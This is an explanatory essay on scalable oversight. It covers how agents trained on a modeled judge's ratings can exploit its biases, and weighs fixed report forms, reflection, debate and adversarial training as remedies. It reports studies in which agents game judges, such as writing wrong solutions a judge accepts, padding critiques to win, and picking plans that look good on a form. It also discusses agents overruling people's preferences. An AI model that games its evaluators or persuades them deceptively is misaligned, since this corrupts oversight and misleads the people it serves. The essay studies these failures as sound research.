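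An agent limited to true presentations couldn't invent details, but it could still use some of what the models learned. The share of campaign statements with populist language rose from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama. In one example, a candidate was first described as a defender of the Constitution and later as an opponent of the radical left's assault on it. Such a change introduces an enemy without necessarily adding a checkable false claim.

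The simulated audience's weaknesses may come from the people it imitates or from GPT-4o-mini itself. El and Zou didn't compare the audience's choices with those of real people, and all 20 characters ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they may have shared its biases. To find out whether accuracy matters, researchers could train the same model against several simulated audiences that differ in how well they predict people, using an equally large search each time, then show the resulting messages to real people. If greater accuracy makes a simulated audience persuadable in the same ways as people, the messages found with the most accurate audience should sway people the most.

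## Making the modeled judge harder to persuade

Developers can make a judge harder to persuade by changing what it sees or how it responds. The simplest change is to stop the agent from writing the presentation.

### A fixed report format

Suppose a town council draws up a one-page form for bus plans, with lines for the average wait, the number of closed stops and the cost, and has its own staff fill it in. Every outcome w then has exactly one presentation, F(w), and the agent's reward is

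R(w) = Ĵ(F(w); θ₀).

The agent can't choose a flattering headline, leave out the closures or add an argument. The judge sees only one true presentation of each plan, so how easily it can be persuaded no longer affects the reward.

A limit on length is a milder version of the same remedy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, limits on length and speed together removed the AI's lead over coached debaters.

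The agent still chooses the outcome, and it can choose one that looks good on the form. In this invented example, nine in ten passengers use busy routes and the rest use quiet ones.

| Plan | Wait on busy routes (minutes) | Wait on quiet routes (minutes) | Average on the form (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current timetable | 10 | 20 | 11.0 |
| A few more buses everywhere | 9.5 | 19 | 10.45 |
| Buses moved from quiet to busy routes | 8 | 30 | 10.2 |

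A judge who sees only the average will prefer to move the buses, even though people on the quiet routes would then wait half an hour. The council could add a line for the longest wait, but the agent might then cut something else that the form leaves out, such as space on the buses. A form with enough lines to cover nearly everything residents care about would be as long as a report, and the rating would then depend on which lines the judge noticed.

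A form also frames the plans it describes. For the programs in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, it would have to count either lives saved or deaths. Whoever designs the form makes that choice, and so decides which way the judge leans. The agent can't switch to the other description, but it can look for plans that the chosen one favors.

### Time to reflect and people to consult

Developers can also model what the resident would say after a month of thought or a long talk with advisers, instead of their first reaction. This helps only as far as reflection makes the resident harder to persuade.

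Discussion may help less than hoped. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had small groups of people read a debate between two AI systems about a little-known scientific or technological development. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about the development, discussed it with the group for three to ten minutes, and chose again. The share who chose correctly was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. Combining votes without discussion, weighted by each voter's confidence, gave the right answer 65.3 percent of the time, the best result for people in the study.

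Carro and colleagues found that panels of identical language models did worse when the models talked to each other. They prompted some models with a correct general belief about the topic and others with an incorrect one. In panels of seven copies of the same model, a model in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, a model in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. If developers simulate a resident consulting the neighbors and run every neighbor on the same language model, they may therefore get more agreement without better judgment.

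The timing of the reflection also matters, because a resident who reads the agent's page and then thinks for a month starts from whatever state the page produced. For the same reason, proponents of the 2022 argument about agents that aim at a rating don't trust evaluators' reflection on a plan that could impair their thinking, even if it lasts thousands of years.

Reflecting before reading avoids part of this problem. The modeled resident could spend the month deciding what to look for in a bus plan, with no input from the agent, and write a checklist. The agent's page can't change the checklist but can still affect how the resident applies it.

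Developers might also improve the judge whenever they improve the agent, on the grounds that checking a plan is easier than devising one. The same proponents reply that checking stops being easier when the agent knows how the judge checks plans and designs its plan to mislead the judge.

### An opponent who argues the other side

In a debate, the agent argues for its plan, a second AI system argues against it, and the judge gives a rating after reading both. If m′ is the opponent's reply, chosen to bring the rating down as far as possible, the agent's reward for an outcome becomes

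R(w) = the highest value, over all m, of [the lowest Ĵ(m, m′; θ₀) over all m′].

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. In a debate, an agent that opens its page with the shorter wait must expect its opponent to produce the map of closed stops.

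Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Two copies of a language model had access to the story, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a wrong one. For comparison, other judges could question a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

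| Help the judge received | Correct answers, language models as judges | Correct answers, people as judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by having them write several drafts and submit the one that another model found most convincing. With language models as judges, this made the judge less accurate when it heard from an unopposed adviser, but more accurate when it heard from opposing debaters. So choosing arguments for their persuasiveness can help the judge instead of harming it if there is an opponent.

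But the debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Without that check, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story. The debaters' main advantage over the judges was having read the story, whereas a future agent might also reason much better than its judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate helped human judges assess contested claims about COVID-19. Those judges likewise saw only the arguments and not the scientific articles behind them.

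Debate helps less reliably when the judge already has all the evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker language models judge stronger ones' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 points in three of five pairings, but had no clear benefit in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just noting that the two sides disagreed. Because they tested only five pairings, they treat this explanation as a hypothesis. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

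These experiments measured how well a judge decides, without training an agent on its decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports training an agent on the decisions of a judge whose parameters stayed fixed. The agent solved math problems, and the judge, a weaker language model, voted eight times on each solution. The agent's reward r was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong and received a reward of 1 − r.

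Without a critic, the agent learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6 percent. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

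The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

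Debate may also improve people's judgments more than those of the models that stand in for them. In the study by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing from a single adviser did not improve it. Among the language models, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A modeled judge can therefore fail to copy a person's ability to recognize the better argument, just as it can fail to copy the person's weaknesses, and a more accurate model should copy both.

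Style can still sway people when they also read an opponent's arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early claim that influences how readers interpret the rest. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points toward that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The uncertainty range is about 3 to 14 points, and the study had too few people to establish the effect of any single technique.

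The rewrites are also a small test of transfer from models to people. Liu and colleagues tried them on six language models and kept only those that moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. The rewrites they kept moved people too. But the opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent could not point out the padding or the fallacy. A response might have reduced the effect.

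Speaking order mattered even more than style. People identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Developers can correct for this by running each debate in both orders. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This gives some support to the idea of a checklist, although those participants may simply have been better at the task.

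Developers could also ask the two AI systems to cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has them reduce a complicated disagreement to simple points that the judge can check, and reports that this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9 percent on average. In the bus example, they might agree that their disagreement depends on how many people use the closed stops, which the council can count. This works only if the disagreement depends on something that someone can check.

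### Finding weak points and training them away

Developers could instead look for a judge's weak points and train it to resist arguments that exploit them. One proposal would do this for people, using three AI systems. The first learns to persuade people of both true and false statements, the second identifies the techniques it used, and the third learns to detect those techniques and warn people. The first system then trains against people who have the warnings, so it has to find new techniques, and the cycle repeats. A person must be able to recognize each technique, given enough time and help, so that people can check a sample of the warnings.

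The most useful warnings concern techniques that are more common in arguments for false statements. Suppose a technique appears in 30 percent of arguments for false statements and 10 percent of arguments for true ones, and half of all statements are false. An argument that uses the technique then has a false conclusion with probability

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

The persuader could practice on the modeled judge, and the developers could then retrain the model to ignore any tricks the persuader found. This cycle would be easier to run with a model than with a human judge.

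The proposal included no experiments, and the evidence on its parts is mixed. In the detective study, the 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Noticing the trick may have helped them resist it, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. Training can also overcorrect, as it did with the reward models that learned to penalize padding even in correct answers. Blocking known tricks can also lead an agent to use subtler ones, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did.

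Some persuasive techniques would remain after any number of cycles, because nobody has found them yet or because people can't recognize them even when someone points them out. Developers could train a detector on signs that people don't understand, but then nobody could check whether it still worked in new situations. An agent optimized for high ratings would also have an incentive to fool the detector. One critic of the proposal worried more that it would succeed, because a tested list of ways to deceive people would be valuable to criminals and autocrats. The critic compared the project to making viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

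The proposal also depends on statements that someone already knows to be true or false. Developers can tell when a judge has accepted a false claim about a bus route, but they have no correct answer to check against when the question is how much a resident should like fresh paint.

### Accuracy against resistance

A fixed form, a month of reflection and an opponent all change the question that the resident answers. The model can still be accurate, since it can predict how the resident would rate a form or a debate, and developers can check at least some of those predictions with real residents. Training away a weak point makes the model answer the same question differently from the resident. If the resident rates the painted stops at 8 after seeing the pictures and the retrained model rates them at 5, the model is wrong about the resident by 3 points, as its developers intended. They can't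 use the resident's ratings to check whether 5 is the right correction, so someone has to decide that the 8 was a mistake and how large the mistake was.

One might hope that enough data about the resident would reveal which responses were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it wouldn't. They describe a person by a reward function R, which covers what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The behavior π is then

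π = p(R).

An observer sees only the behavior π and must infer both the planner p and the reward function R. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. The table lists five explanations for why a resident approves of plan B after seeing the pictures.

| What the resident wants | How the resident decides |
|---|---|
| Short waits and nearby stops | Sensibly, except that pictures have too much influence |
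| Long waits and distant stops | By the exact reverse of the method above |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed rule that gives a response to every page |
| To respond to every page exactly as they do | Perfectly |
| To avoid responding as they do | As badly as possible, always doing what they want least |

All five predict the same response to every page, so observing the resident further can't rule any of them out. In the worst case, an agent that guesses wrong loses at least half as much value as it possibly could.

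Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the resident's behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behavior. The last three explanations in the table add only a few lines to that program. The sensible explanation has to specify how strongly pictures, anchors and every other influence affect the resident in every situation, so it is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it. They do prove that reversing both the wants and the method adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't even be used to distinguish what the resident wants from its opposite. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because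 someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation happened to be short.

Hibbard's 2012 scheme divides a program's score by four for every extra bit, so an explanation only ten bits longer than its rival starts with a score about a million times lower. His scheme avoids the problem by using the modeled people's ratings with their mistakes included. The penalty on length would not help a designer who wanted to remove the mistakes.

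### Assumptions that could settle it

To choose among the explanations, developers need assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them.

The usual assumption is that people mostly choose what they want and otherwise make random errors. This rules out the last row of the table, but it handles systematic errors badly. If pictures sway the resident every time, a model built on this assumption will represent the resident as loving fresh paint. Developers could start from this assumption and then let the model learn a more complicated planner that fits the person's behavior better.

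Designers could also use people's judgments of each other. People often agree about who is being irrational. Behavior alone can't justify these judgments, so people must share some assumptions that designers could try to write down.

Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. Her call makes sense under both explanations, even though they give her opposite goals. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning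 is above one half or below it.

This works only if the quantity labeled "chance of winning" is labeled correctly, and nothing in a brain has a label. A modeled judge can also predict the resident perfectly while working quite differently inside, so examining the model may not show how the resident decides.

### Whose standards the corrected judge applies

People who favor correcting the judge can point to mistakes that almost anyone would disown, such as choosing the worse pair of bets in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. A faithful model would keep approving that pair, even though the people it represents would be annoyed to learn what they had chosen. On this view, copying a person's mistakes is a poor way to represent them, and a judge unaffected by manipulation would represent them better than one that is swayed by it.

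The opposing view is that the corrected judge applies its designer's standards, though it is presented as a model of the resident. Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to worry about this, although they believe some assumptions are unavoidable. Judgments of what is rational differ between and within cultures, and one person's judgment can change. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. The order of questions can also affect what people say they value. So asking the resident which responses were mistakes gives the agent or the designer another chance to persuade the resident.

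The designer also has to choose the size of each correction. Everyone may agree that an irrelevant number shouldn't affect what people pay, but its effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine, and nobody can say exactly how large it is for a given person. The agent's choice of bus plan can depend on whether the rating of the painted stops drops from 8 to 6 or to 4. If the resident simply enjoys a bright bus stop, the rating shouldn't be reduced at all.

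An agent with a theory of someone's mistakes also has grounds to overrule that person. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an agent overrides people's preferences when it puts them in a situation where they act badly according to their own reward function, as a manipulative advertisement does. But whether an advertisement counts as manipulative then depends on which reward function the designer has attributed to the buyer. And if people are irrational, an agent that best served their supposed preferences would take decisions away from them.

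Correction is easiest to justify when someone can demonstrate the mistake without deciding what the person ought to want, as with the two bets or a false belief that a stop is closing. It is hardest to justify in cases like the disease problem, where neither description is the right one and neither choice is clearly wrong. Much of what makes one page about a bus plan more persuasive than another falls between these extremes. Developers could keep the faithful model and store each correction separately, with its size and the reason for it. They could then keep testing the model against the resident's real ratings, and the resident could see which ratings the developers had overruled and could object.
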